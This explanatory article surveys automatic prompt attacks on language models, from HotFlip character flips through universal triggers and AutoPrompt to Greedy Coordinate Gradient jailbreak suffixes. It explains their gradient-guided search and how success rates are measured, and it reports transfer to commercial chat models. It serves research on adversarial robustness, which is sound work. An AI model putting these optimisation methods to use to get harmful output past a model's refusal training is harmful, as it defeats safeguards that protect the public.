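# Automatic prompt attacks on language models from 2017 to mid-2023 and the reasons for their limited success

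## What an automatic prompt attack is and what counts as success

An automatic prompt attack is a program that searches for text that makes a language model misbehave. The program starts from arbitrary text, measures how close the model comes to an unwanted output, changes a word or a few characters, and measures again. Nobody has to think of persuasive wording, and the resulting text is often gibberish. A hand-written jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt in ordinary language that a person writes to get a chat model to do something it was trained to refuse.

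Researchers published the main search methods between 2017 and early 2023. Most of these methods targeted classifiers, which sort texts into categories, or small models without safety training, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. They remained largely untested on chat models trained to refuse harmful requests until the summer of 2023. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried two of the existing methods on such a model, with very little success (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues compared three existing methods with a new one of their own (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*).

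### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. According to *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024), a vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 300,000 tokens, and each embedding consists of 1,024 to 16,384 numbers. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have embeddings that are close together, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) explains.

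Attackers can also represent a token as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's position and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so every step from the vector to the model's output is ordinary arithmetic on real numbers. An attacker can therefore calculate how the output would change if the 1 shrank slightly and one of the zeros grew, even though no text corresponds to such a mixture.

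For each token in the vocabulary, the model outputs the probability that this token comes next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of an unfinished sentence that naturally ends with the German capital. The model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. To produce a longer text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

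The probability of a whole string then follows from the chain rule of probability, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes as the starting point of language modelling. For a prompt x and a string of three tokens it reads:

p(y₁y₂y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x y₁) × p(y₃ | x y₁ y₂)

The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the string has a probability of 0.045. One very unlikely token therefore makes the whole string unlikely. Length alone also lowers the probability, so sixteen tokens at 0.9 each give a product of only about 0.19.

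### The attack as a search

An attacker who wants a particular output needs a single number to improve. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target string, which goes by the name of the loss:

L(x) = −log p(target | x)

The loss is zero when the model gives the target a probability of 1 and grows as the target becomes less likely. For the string with probability 0.045, it is about 3.1. Taking the logarithm also turns the long product into a sum. Zou and colleagues write the attack as a minimisation problem. The attacker controls some positions in the input, and the rest stay fixed. The task is to choose one token from the vocabulary for each controlled position so that L(x) is as small as possible.

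The target string usually stands in for what the attacker wants. A harmful request has many possible answers, with no single right one to target, so both 2023 studies target only the first few words. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins its response with harmful text continues producing it without further steering. But the loss measures only the opening words, so a prompt can have a low loss without achieving the attacker's purpose. For example, Zou and colleagues describe a prompt that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke, which makes an agreeable first word more likely without making the harmful answer more likely.

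For images, this kind of minimisation is routine. A digital picture is a grid of brightness values, and the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each value changes slightly. In gradient descent, the attacker shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The result is still a picture after every step. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the continuous domain of images as an advantage for the attacker and the discrete domain of text as one of the main difficulties in attacking language systems. Text is discrete because it is made of numbered tokens with nothing between them, and tokens with adjacent numbers, such as 4,817 and 4,818, may be unrelated words.

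An attacker can use gradient descent to optimise the embeddings, which are continuous. The result is a soft prompt, a sequence of optimised vectors, and Zou and colleagues report that constructing attacks in this form is "a relatively trivial process". But the optimised vectors typically match no real tokens, and a public chat window accepts only text. The attacker must therefore replace whole tokens, and each replacement is a large step, while the gradient describes only the effect of very small ones. Gradient-guided token swaps, which the 2017 method HotFlip applied to text classifiers, use the gradient as a rough estimate of the effect of a full replacement.

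An attacker can't try every possible prompt. If the attacker controls 20 tokens, the length that Zou and colleagues allowed every method in their comparison, and the vocabulary has 32,000 entries, there are 32,000²⁰ possible prompts, or about 10⁹⁰. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate about 10¹³⁵ possibilities for 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,500.

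Changing one token at a time is far more manageable, since 20 positions with 32,000 choices each make 640,000 variants of a given prompt. Testing them all still takes a lot of computation, because the model must process each variant to compute its exact loss. In the July 2023 comparison, the new method and AutoPrompt, from 2020, each evaluated 512 candidates per step for 500 steps. That makes 256,000 candidates, or 40% of the number in a single exhaustive round of one-token changes. Much therefore depends on how a method picks the few variants it tests. A search that accepts only single-token changes that lower the loss can also get stuck where two tokens would have to change together.

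Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Attackers who have the weights have white-box access, while those who can only submit inputs and observe outputs have black-box access. (NIST instead defines the terms by the attacker's knowledge, and counts knowledge of the training data as part of the white-box case.) The main reason for assuming white-box access, as NIST explains, is to test a system against the worst-case adversary, even though most companies keep the weights of their commercial chatbots private. An attacker can also optimise a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one, in the hope that the attack transfers.

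### What a chat model adds

A base model, which is a language model that has had only its first training, only continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It adds George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a fragment about plant breeders' rights. Carlini and colleagues suggest that base models fail to follow instructions because internet text contains few pairs of instructions and answers. That text also contains a lot of abuse and profanity, which base models reproduce.

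Developers correct this in further rounds of training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on tasks stated as instructions, together with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their preferences. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. In the literature on prompt attacks, an aligned model is a chat model that has learned in this way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a much narrower sense than the word has elsewhere. The training makes the model likely to open its response with a refusal and unlikely to open with harmful text. A harmful opening remains possible, because the formula that produces the probabilities never yields exactly zero. An automatic attack succeeds only if some prompt can raise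 that small probability far enough and a program can find that prompt.

Chat models add a further obstacle because the user's message never reaches the model by itself. The chat application inserts the message into a template, with special markers that show where each message begins and ends. Any earlier conversation comes before the message, and a marker that opens the model's turn comes after it. Carlini and colleagues write the complete input as P_pre, X, P_post, where the attacker controls only X.

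P_post is the part that makes the attack harder. Some earlier experiments let the attacker choose every token up to the start of the output, so a prompt could end mid-phrase and leave the model to complete it. With a chat template, the marker always comes last, and the model's training favours a fresh and polite reply after it. The attacker therefore has to influence the output without controlling the tokens just before it, which Carlini and colleagues judge to be much harder.

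### Four measures of success

Papers on prompt attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's criterion for success. The criteria vary considerably, and four matter for the period from 2017 to 2023.

The oldest criterion for success is a changed class label. For example, a classifier rates a film review as positive, the attack alters some characters or words, and the classifier then rates it as negative. A program can easily check whether the label changed. But a human must still read the altered review as positive, because otherwise the new label is correct. Zou and colleagues suspect that this concern with preserving meaning, which made sense for classifiers, shaped later work on language models, where it was largely unnecessary.

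For a model that writes text, the simplest criterion for success is a toxic word in the output. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as successful if the chosen word appears anywhere in the response, though they acknowledge that this test is weak. For example, it counts as a success a response in which Vicuna, an open chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, produced the required insult but immediately added that it was kidding and would be glad to help. The researchers noticed fewer than ten errors of this kind, so the effect on their results is probably small.

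A stricter criterion requires the model to output an exact target string. Zou and colleagues compiled 500 harmful strings for this test, ranging from 3 to 44 tokens and averaging 16. The attack fails if even one token differs, however harmful the rest of the output is.

The last criterion is compliance with a harmful request. Zou and colleagues wrote 500 such requests and counted any reasonable attempt to carry one out as a success, whatever its wording. This criterion comes closest to what people fear from jailbreaks, but it requires a person or program to judge whether an answer is a reasonable attempt.

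An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the criterion used. In the July 2023 study, AutoPrompt made the smaller Vicuna model produce the exact target string in 25% of cases and a compliant answer in 95%. The algorithm, model and number of tokens were the same for both figures. Comparing the 25% with another method's compliance rate would wrongly suggest that AutoPrompt was a poor attack on Vicuna.

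Two compliance rates may not be comparable, because the rate depends heavily on the evaluator. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight attacks on the same 50 requests with three automatic evaluators. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, Zou and colleagues' method, scored 90% on Vicuna when the evaluator only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, 36% with a trained classifier, and 34% with a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong scored 96.0% across three models by the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% by the language model's grades. In 31 of 50 responses that the researchers inspected, Vicuna had just translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor an answer.

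An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two success rates is meaningful only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. They criticise a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same Llama 2 model. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the gap is little evidence of which attack is better.

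Comparisons within one study that use the same criterion and budget avoid most of these problems, but the judge's errors can still distort them. If α is the true success rate, a judge that accepts a share t of the real successes and a share f of the failures will on average report a rate of tα + f(1 − α). Both t and f can differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%.

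## HotFlip: estimating the effect of a text change from one gradient

In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues attacked text classifiers that read one character at a time. To find the most damaging character changes without running the classifier on every altered text, they computed one gradient and used it to estimate the effect of every possible single-character change. Su and colleagues point out that AutoPrompt and Greedy Coordinate Gradient later applied the same estimate to prompts.

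### A character flip as a vector

The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector over its alphabet, so replacing the character a with b moves the 1 from a's entry to b's. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this replacement a flip and represent it as a vector with −1 at a's entry, +1 at b's entry, and zeros everywhere else in the text.

The loss J in this attack is the negative log-probability of the correct category. The attacker wants the classifier to be wrong and so tries to raise J, whereas an attacker who wants a particular output tries to lower the loss on that output. The gradient of J contains a number for each alphabet character at each position, which gives the rate at which J would rise if that entry grew slightly. The directional derivative, which is the rate of change along the flip vector, is the difference between two of these numbers:

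estimated change in J = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

If the gradient entry is 0.9 for the new character and 0.2 for the old one, the estimated increase in the loss is 0.7. The attacker needs one forward pass, which runs the text through the classifier, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. To find the best flip, the attacker then computes this difference for every possible flip and sorts the results.

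HotFlip can also insert and delete characters. An insertion shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, and a deletion shifts it to the left, so the method treats each as a series of flips. A long series would get a large score just because it contains many flips, so the method divides the score by the length of the vector representing the change, which is √(2N) for N flips.

### Searching for several flips

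One flip is often too few to change the classifier's answer, so HotFlip uses beam search, which tracks several partly altered texts at once. In each round, the attacker computes a new gradient for each text, applies the most promising flips and keeps the best results. The score of a sequence of flips is the sum of their effects, each estimated from the text just before that flip.

If the search keeps b texts and makes at most r flips, it needs O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing the exact loss of every possible flip would take O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the length of the text in characters and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, with b = 10 and r = 20, the gradient method needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while exact testing needs about 2.8 million forward passes.

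In a follow-up paper, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, three of the HotFlip researchers improved the ranking (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018). They scored each text by its true loss so far plus the estimated effect of the next change, which worked better than adding up the estimates for all the changes.

### Results on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of 120,000 training and 7,600 test articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The attacker could change at most 10% of an article's characters and kept 10 texts in the beam. A change also had to produce a string outside the classifier's vocabulary, because turning one real word into another is more likely to alter the meaning.

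The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required at least 0.9 confidence in the wrong category. When the required confidence was 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In a report about the centenary of a South African township, changing one letter in the word "mood" moved the classifier from 57% confidence in world news to 95% confidence in science and technology. An attacker who tried random character changes without using gradients had much less success.

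The HotFlip paper attributes this fragility to how character-level models represent words. A word-level model maps every unknown string to the same "unknown" token, but a character-level model computes a separate vector for any string, and one wrong letter can move that vector far. After a one-letter change to "local", for example, the closest words to the new vector were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was no longer among the closest.

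They also tried adversarial training, which means adding attacked texts to the training data. To save time, they applied all the flips at once after a single backward pass when attacking the training texts, but used the full beam search for the test attack. The table compares this training method with two alternatives and gives results on the full test set, with no minimum confidence.

| Training data | Error on normal articles | Attack success rate |
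|---|---|---|
| Normal articles only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Plus random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Plus noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Plus HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip examples gave the best defence and slightly improved accuracy on normal articles. The attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute mainly to the test attack being stronger than the one used in training.

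HotFlip needs the classifier's weights, but its output can help attack a system whose weights are private. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) ran HotFlip on their own classifier for toxic comments and trained a second network to imitate its flips. They used this network against Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. The attack removed the "toxic" label from 42% of 136 toxic comments.

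### Where the estimate goes wrong

The estimate extends the slope at the current text in a straight line to the new character or token, but the true loss may curve.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose each token's embedding is a single number e, the loss is (e − 1)², and the attacker wants to lower it. The current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The estimated change in loss is this slope times the distance to the candidate token.

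| Candidate's position | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −6 | +3 |

The best choice is the token at 1, which brings the loss to zero. The method instead picks the token at 3, the worst of the three, and the loss rises to 4. The slope correctly shows that moving right lowers the loss at first, but not where the curve turns upward again.

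Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, write the estimate as the difference between the new and old embeddings, multiplied by the gradient. The predicted gain in a given direction therefore grows with distance. As a result, the method tends to favour distant tokens, for which a straight-line estimate is least reliable.

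Several researchers have measured the estimate's error. For character flips in German sentences, Ebrahimi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the estimated and true increases in a translation model's loss (1 would mean identical rankings). The estimates also varied less than the true changes. *Make Text Unlearnable*, a 2023 study of word swaps in film reviews, found that the estimate always had the right sign but could be far too small. In one case, the loss fell by 0.37, but the predicted fall was 0.0012. The study's formula leaves out the term for the old word, which may explain part of the gap.

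An attacker can tolerate errors in the estimated size of each swap's effect if the swaps are ranked well, but with whole tokens the ranking is also unreliable. In an attack on a text-retrieval model, Su and colleagues found that the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used the estimate to search for text that strongly activates chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest at a position, although those near the top produced a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

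The estimate is thus more useful for narrowing the candidates than for choosing the best one. Gil and colleagues reduced the average number of flips from 4.5 to 3.2 by computing the exact loss of promising candidates, but each attack took nearly three times as much computation. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a similar procedure to test GPT-2, with a shortlist of 50 tokens per position.

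### Why the meaning had to stay the same

A change in the model's label counts as a success only if the original label still fits the altered text, so turning "this was a good movie" into "this was a bad movie" does not count. Attackers can usually meet this condition for images by keeping the change to each pixel too small to see. In text, a reader can notice even one altered letter, so researchers had to decide which visible changes were acceptable. Different attacks enforced different combinations of requirements. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) sorts the usual ones into four groups: the text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and look unaltered to a reader.

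Misspellings meet the first requirement fairly easily, since people can usually guess the intended word. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on human readers with 600 news articles, half of them altered to fool the classifier. The readers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

Whole words are harder. For a word-level test, the researchers attacked a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and they imposed three rules:

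- The embeddings of the old and new words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.
- Both words had to be the same part of speech.
- The attacker could not replace very common words such as "the", or swap one form of a word for another form of it.

Under these rules, HotFlip found adversarial examples with one or two changed words for only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Some were strange, such as a scathing review that the classifier mislabelled after "good" was replaced with the stronger "terrific".

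The experiment was not run without the rules, so it can't show how much of the low success rate they caused. Other studies suggest that such rules caused much of it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, had also used gradients to choose replacement words for film reviews, but without requiring the new words to fit. They fooled their classifier on all 2,000 training reviews by changing about 9 of the 71 words in an average review. Morris and colleagues compared loose and strict rules using an existing attack that swaps words for synonyms. Human judges often disagreed that the altered texts kept their original meaning. When the researchers tightened the similarity thresholds and added a grammar check, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

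Restricting replacements to words with nearby embeddings makes them more likely to keep the meaning and makes the straight-line estimate more likely to hold, as Michel and colleagues note. In the one-dimensional example, a rule against moving further than 1 would exclude the token at 3, and the method would pick the best token. But the restriction also excludes many damaging changes. When Michel and colleagues replaced one word per sentence in a French–English translation model, unrestricted swaps lowered the translation score by about 26%, compared with 15% for swaps among the ten nearest neighbours.

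### From wrong answers to chosen outputs

Early text attacks had to preserve meaning, so the attacker started from a real text and made a few small edits to try to cause an error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised the wider field, which then worked mostly on images, for assuming such limits without asking whether real attackers faced them. They give the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The match has to remain watchable, but the viewers won't mind obvious cropping. The least constrained attacker they describe can submit any input at all. A person trying to jailbreak a chat model is in this position, with no original text to preserve.

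Researchers had reason to pursue more specific goals when attacking translation systems. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. In their 2018 experiments, they tried to remove a chosen word from a translation or replace it with another. They only had to change the loss, raising it on a word to remove that word or lowering it on a new word to insert it.

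These goals were also a better test of the gradient. To remove a particular word, the gradient-guided attack needed 1.9 character changes on average, compared with 6.5 for random edits. Random edits did almost as well as gradient-guided ones when the aim was only to ruin a translation. Inserting a character into every German word reduced the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality from 0 to 100, to 4.31 with random insertions and 3.91 with gradient-guided ones.

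Inserting a chosen word was much harder, especially if the model had originally given that word a low probability. Attempts to replace a word in the translation with the model's hundredth most likely word for that position succeeded less than a tenth as often as attempts with its second most likely word.

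## Universal triggers and AutoPrompt: one token sequence for many inputs

HotFlip edits each text separately, so fooling a classifier on a thousand articles takes a thousand searches. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for a universal adversarial trigger, a short token sequence that works when added to any input. Finding a trigger requires white-box access, but anyone can then paste it in front of a new text without that access.

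A trigger also mostly avoids the problem of changing the text's meaning, because the original text stays intact after it. The researchers therefore did not need HotFlip's rules about similar embeddings and parts of speech. For film reviews, they barred only words that express an opinion, because putting "amazing" in front of a scathing review would be a trivial way to make it look positive.

### Searching over a batch of texts

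The attacker chooses an output, such as the label "negative", and minimises the average loss on it over many inputs:

L(t) = average over inputs x of −log p(target | t x)

Here t is the trigger and t x is the trigger followed by the input. A low average loss does not guarantee success on every input. Suppose a classifier has two categories and one trigger gives the target category a loss of 0.6 on each of ten reviews. The target then has a probability of 0.55, so the classifier chooses it for all ten. A second trigger has a loss of 0.1 on nine reviews and 4 on the tenth. It fails on the tenth review, even though its average loss is lower, at 0.49.

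The search runs as follows:

1. The attacker fills the trigger with copies of one common word, such as "the", and attaches it to every text in a batch.
2. One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss for each trigger token, averaged over the batch.
3. For each position, the attacker scores every token in the vocabulary with HotFlip's estimate and shortlists the k tokens with the largest predicted fall in loss.
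4. Starting at the leftmost position, the attacker inserts each shortlisted token in turn and runs the model on the batch to get the exact loss.
5. The attacker keeps the b triggers with the lowest loss, moves one position to the right and tests that position's shortlist on each of them. At the end of the trigger, the process starts again with another batch.

Scoring the whole vocabulary takes less compute than running the model once, so most of the compute goes to the exact tests. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues kept one trigger at a time and tested 100 candidates at each of six positions, or 600 tests per pass along the trigger. For a reading task, they kept five triggers and tested 20 candidates for each, or up to 100 tests per position.

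The exact tests correct the error in the one-dimensional example above, where the gradient ranked the token at 3 first and the best token, at 1, second. A search with k = 2 computes both losses, 4 and 0, and chooses the token at 1. The gradient only has to put a good token on the shortlist. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, testing more candidates greatly improved the triggers for film reviews. Keeping several triggers at once made little difference for classifiers but helped considerably on the reading task.

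The method of ranking candidates by gradient and then testing them exactly is older than AutoPrompt (2020). An appendix to the 2019 trigger paper describes it and notes a similar suggestion by He and Glass, and Gil and colleagues had used it on character flips a few months earlier. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, trace the method to HotFlip and the trigger paper. Zou and colleagues present their own search, which also works this way, as a simple extension of AutoPrompt, which can give the impression that exact testing began there.

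### Results on classifiers and a reading task

The largest effect came in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues used SNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs, and put a single word in front of the second sentence. On pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, accuracy fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. Adding a particular negative pronoun made one classifier label 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. The search used the gradients of two classifiers, but a third classifier not used in the search lost just as much accuracy. Pairs that were contradictions were much harder to attack, and accuracy on them fell by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

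A three-word trigger cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more, from 46% with one word to 13% with ten. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) repeated the attack on newer models, where five tokens cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4% and ten tokens cut it to 0.4%.

The attack on reading comprehension came closer to choosing the model's output. In SQuAD, a collection of questions about short paragraphs, the model answers by marking a passage in the paragraph. The attacker picked a false answer in advance, such as "new york" for every "where" question, and added a sentence of about ten tokens containing it to the start of each paragraph. The search optimised only the tokens around the answer. An attack succeeded if the model marked exactly the false answer. The table gives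 the success rates on BiDAF, the model used in the search, and on a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, which change with a word's context.

| Question type | False answer alone, BiDAF | Full trigger, BiDAF | Full trigger, ELMo version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 31.6% | 49.7% |
| Who | 13.8% | 48.3% | 4.2% |
| When | 28.6% | 44.0% | 31.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 46.7% | 5.9% |

The false answer alone did much worse, so the surrounding tokens contributed to the attack. They also worked with other false answers. When the researchers replaced only "new york" with "los angeles", the success rate rose to 49.2%. The abstract's figure of 72% for "why" questions comes from a shortened trigger on the ELMo version. Removing tokens always weakened the triggers on BiDAF itself but could strengthen them on the ELMo version, which suggests that some tokens had been fitted specifically to BiDAF.

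### The trigger for GPT-2

For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues wanted a trigger that would make the model produce racist text whatever the user wrote after it. They searched for a trigger that raised the average probability of a set of racist texts. They could not use a single target sentence, because a good language model continues the user's text grammatically and no one sentence fits every beginning. They first took the texts from tweets, and later found that thirty statements they wrote themselves worked about as well, even without any user text in the optimisation.

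The result was a nonsensical trigger of six word pieces, one of which names a racial group. The researchers prompted the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, with the trigger alone and labelled 100 continuations by hand. They judged 63 to be explicitly racist. The group's name by itself led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 samples, so the other tokens mattered. The same trigger produced 58 explicitly racist samples out of 100 on the 345-million-parameter version, which was not used in the search. Each sample was supposed to receive one of four labels, but the reported counts for the smaller model add up to 110, so at least one count is wrong.

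These rates are weak evidence of how well triggers would work on chat models. GPT-2 was not trained to refuse, so the trigger only had to make racist text, which the model could already produce, more likely. Any racist continuation counted as a success. To get a chat model to carry out a particular request, an attacker must overcome its strong tendency to decline and obtain an answer to that request.

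### Shortcuts in the training data

Wallace and colleagues also asked why a single word could defeat an inference classifier. They suspected artefacts, which are accidental regularities in a dataset that let a model guess the label without doing the task. To look for them, they computed each word's pointwise mutual information with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

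The PMI is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of pairs containing a certain word are, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1.

Most of the trigger words ranked near the top by PMI with the label they caused. The negative pronoun had the highest PMI with "contradiction" of any word in SNLI. An attacker with a copy of the dataset could have done almost as well without the search, by counting words and using those with the highest PMI as triggers. When the researchers tried this, three of these words cut one classifier's accuracy to between 1.45% and 3.77% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first.

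An artefact may also explain why true contradictions resist the triggers. Classifiers tend to decide that a second sentence follows from the first if the two share many words. A fixed trigger cannot create that overlap, because the first sentence is different every time.

The reading triggers exploited a different shortcut. The model apparently selected a phrase of the right type with suitable words around it. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, such as "where?", the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. Word counts did not fully explain the triggers' success, since the best of twenty triggers that the researchers assembled from high-PMI words did only slightly better than the false answer alone.

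Shared shortcuts could plausibly explain the transfer in these experiments, because the classifiers and reading models were trained on the same datasets as the models under attack. Wallace and colleagues left open whether a trigger could work across datasets.

### AutoPrompt: the same search for a different purpose

A year later, two of the same researchers, Wallace and Singh, helped adapt the trigger search to measure what models have learned. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two masked language models, which fill in a blank in a text. Other researchers had tested such models with hand-written sentences like "Obama was born in ___", but a model may fail such a test because of the wording, even if it could supply the fact after a better prompt.

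AutoPrompt builds the prompt from the original input, a few trigger tokens and a blank. For a film review, the model's prediction for the blank has to yield a verdict, so the method assigns several words to each label and adds up their probabilities:

p(positive | prompt) = sum of p(blank = w | prompt) over all words w assigned to "positive"

A separate procedure picks these words automatically. For "positive" it found "marvelous", but also less obvious fragments such as "philanthrop".

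The search then improves the trigger one position at a time. It computes the gradient for that position on a batch of examples, shortlists the k tokens with the largest predicted gain, evaluates each exactly on a second batch, and keeps the best for the next step. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass to rank the tokens, plus k forward passes to test the shortlist. At the end, the method returns the trigger that did best on held-out examples during the run, which guards against choosing one that fits only the latest batch.

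The table compares the results with those from hand-written prompts on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and on LAMA, a set of facts with the last item left blank. For LAMA, it gives the share of facts for which the model's first choice was correct.

| Test | Model | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% |
| LAMA | BERT | 31.1% | 43.3% |

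The best earlier method that used a single prompt per type of fact had reached 34.1% on LAMA by mining and paraphrasing sentences. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 96.7% on SST-2, so a few tokens recovered most of that performance without changing the model. The prompts were mostly ungrammatical. For example, the prompt for players' positions in sports teams strung together words such as "striker", "baseman" and "defensive".

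AutoPrompt's effect on LAMA accuracy varied widely between relations. For musicians' genres, accuracy rose from 0.75% with the hand-written prompt to 55.42% with AutoPrompt. For capital cities it fell from 73.93% to 40.17%, perhaps partly because AutoPrompt had only 310 training examples for that relation, against 1,000 for many others. Some of the gains may not come from the model's knowledge. Shin and colleagues kept proper nouns and known answers out of the trigger so that it could not contain the solution, but they acknowledge that with unbalanced data the prompts often just made the most common answer more likely.

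Shin and colleagues interpret a successful prompt as a lower bound on the model's knowledge. If a prompt elicits a fact, the model has stored it, but a failed search may have missed a prompt that works. This is a particular concern because they describe their greedy search as "sometimes brittle". Likewise, a failed search for an attack does not prove that a model is safe.

### How AutoPrompt became an attack baseline

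The search procedure is the same whatever the target is for. Replacing a correct fact with a harmful string changes the loss, but not how the search ranks candidate tokens, shortlists them and tests the shortlist exactly. Shin and colleagues noted that the method would also work on models that continue text, provided that the predicted token came at the end of the prompt. They also released their code. By 2023 researchers were again using the search for attacks, its original purpose.

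Jones and colleagues compared their method with two leading existing ones, including AutoPrompt, and theirs found more examples of unwanted behaviour in GPT-2. Zou and colleagues included AutoPrompt in their July 2023 comparison on chat models and changed one of its steps to create Greedy Coordinate Gradient. AutoPrompt selects a position in advance and tests candidate tokens only there, whereas Greedy Coordinate Gradient draws candidates from all positions at every step.

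Restricting a step to one position can waste computation. Su and colleagues give a two-token example in which no candidate at the chosen position helps. A search that picks positions at random then has a one-in-two chance of choosing the same position again and repeating the same tests. In their attack on text-retrieval models, they compared testing 150 candidates at one random position with testing the top five candidates at each of the 30 positions, moving on to the next five if none of those helped. Spreading the tests across positions raised the success rate against one retrieval model by 15 percentage points on one dataset and 17 on another.

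### Do triggers transfer to aligned models?

Zou and colleagues revived the universal trigger for chat models. They averaged the loss over 25 harmful requests and several versions of Vicuna and of Guanaco, another open chat model, and added the resulting sequence to the end of each request as a suffix. They then tested it on 388 new requests and on commercial models whose weights they did not have. A single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 29.1% with GPT-4 and 1.8% with Claude 2. When they counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, the rates were 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%.

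Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim that triggers transfer generally, using 13 open models. They optimised three triggers for each source model or group of models, running Greedy Coordinate Gradient for up to 24 hours per trigger. They used Llama Guard, a trained classifier, to judge whether responses were harmful. They then subtracted the success rate without the trigger from the rate with it, so that a model that answered harmful requests anyway did not inflate the result.

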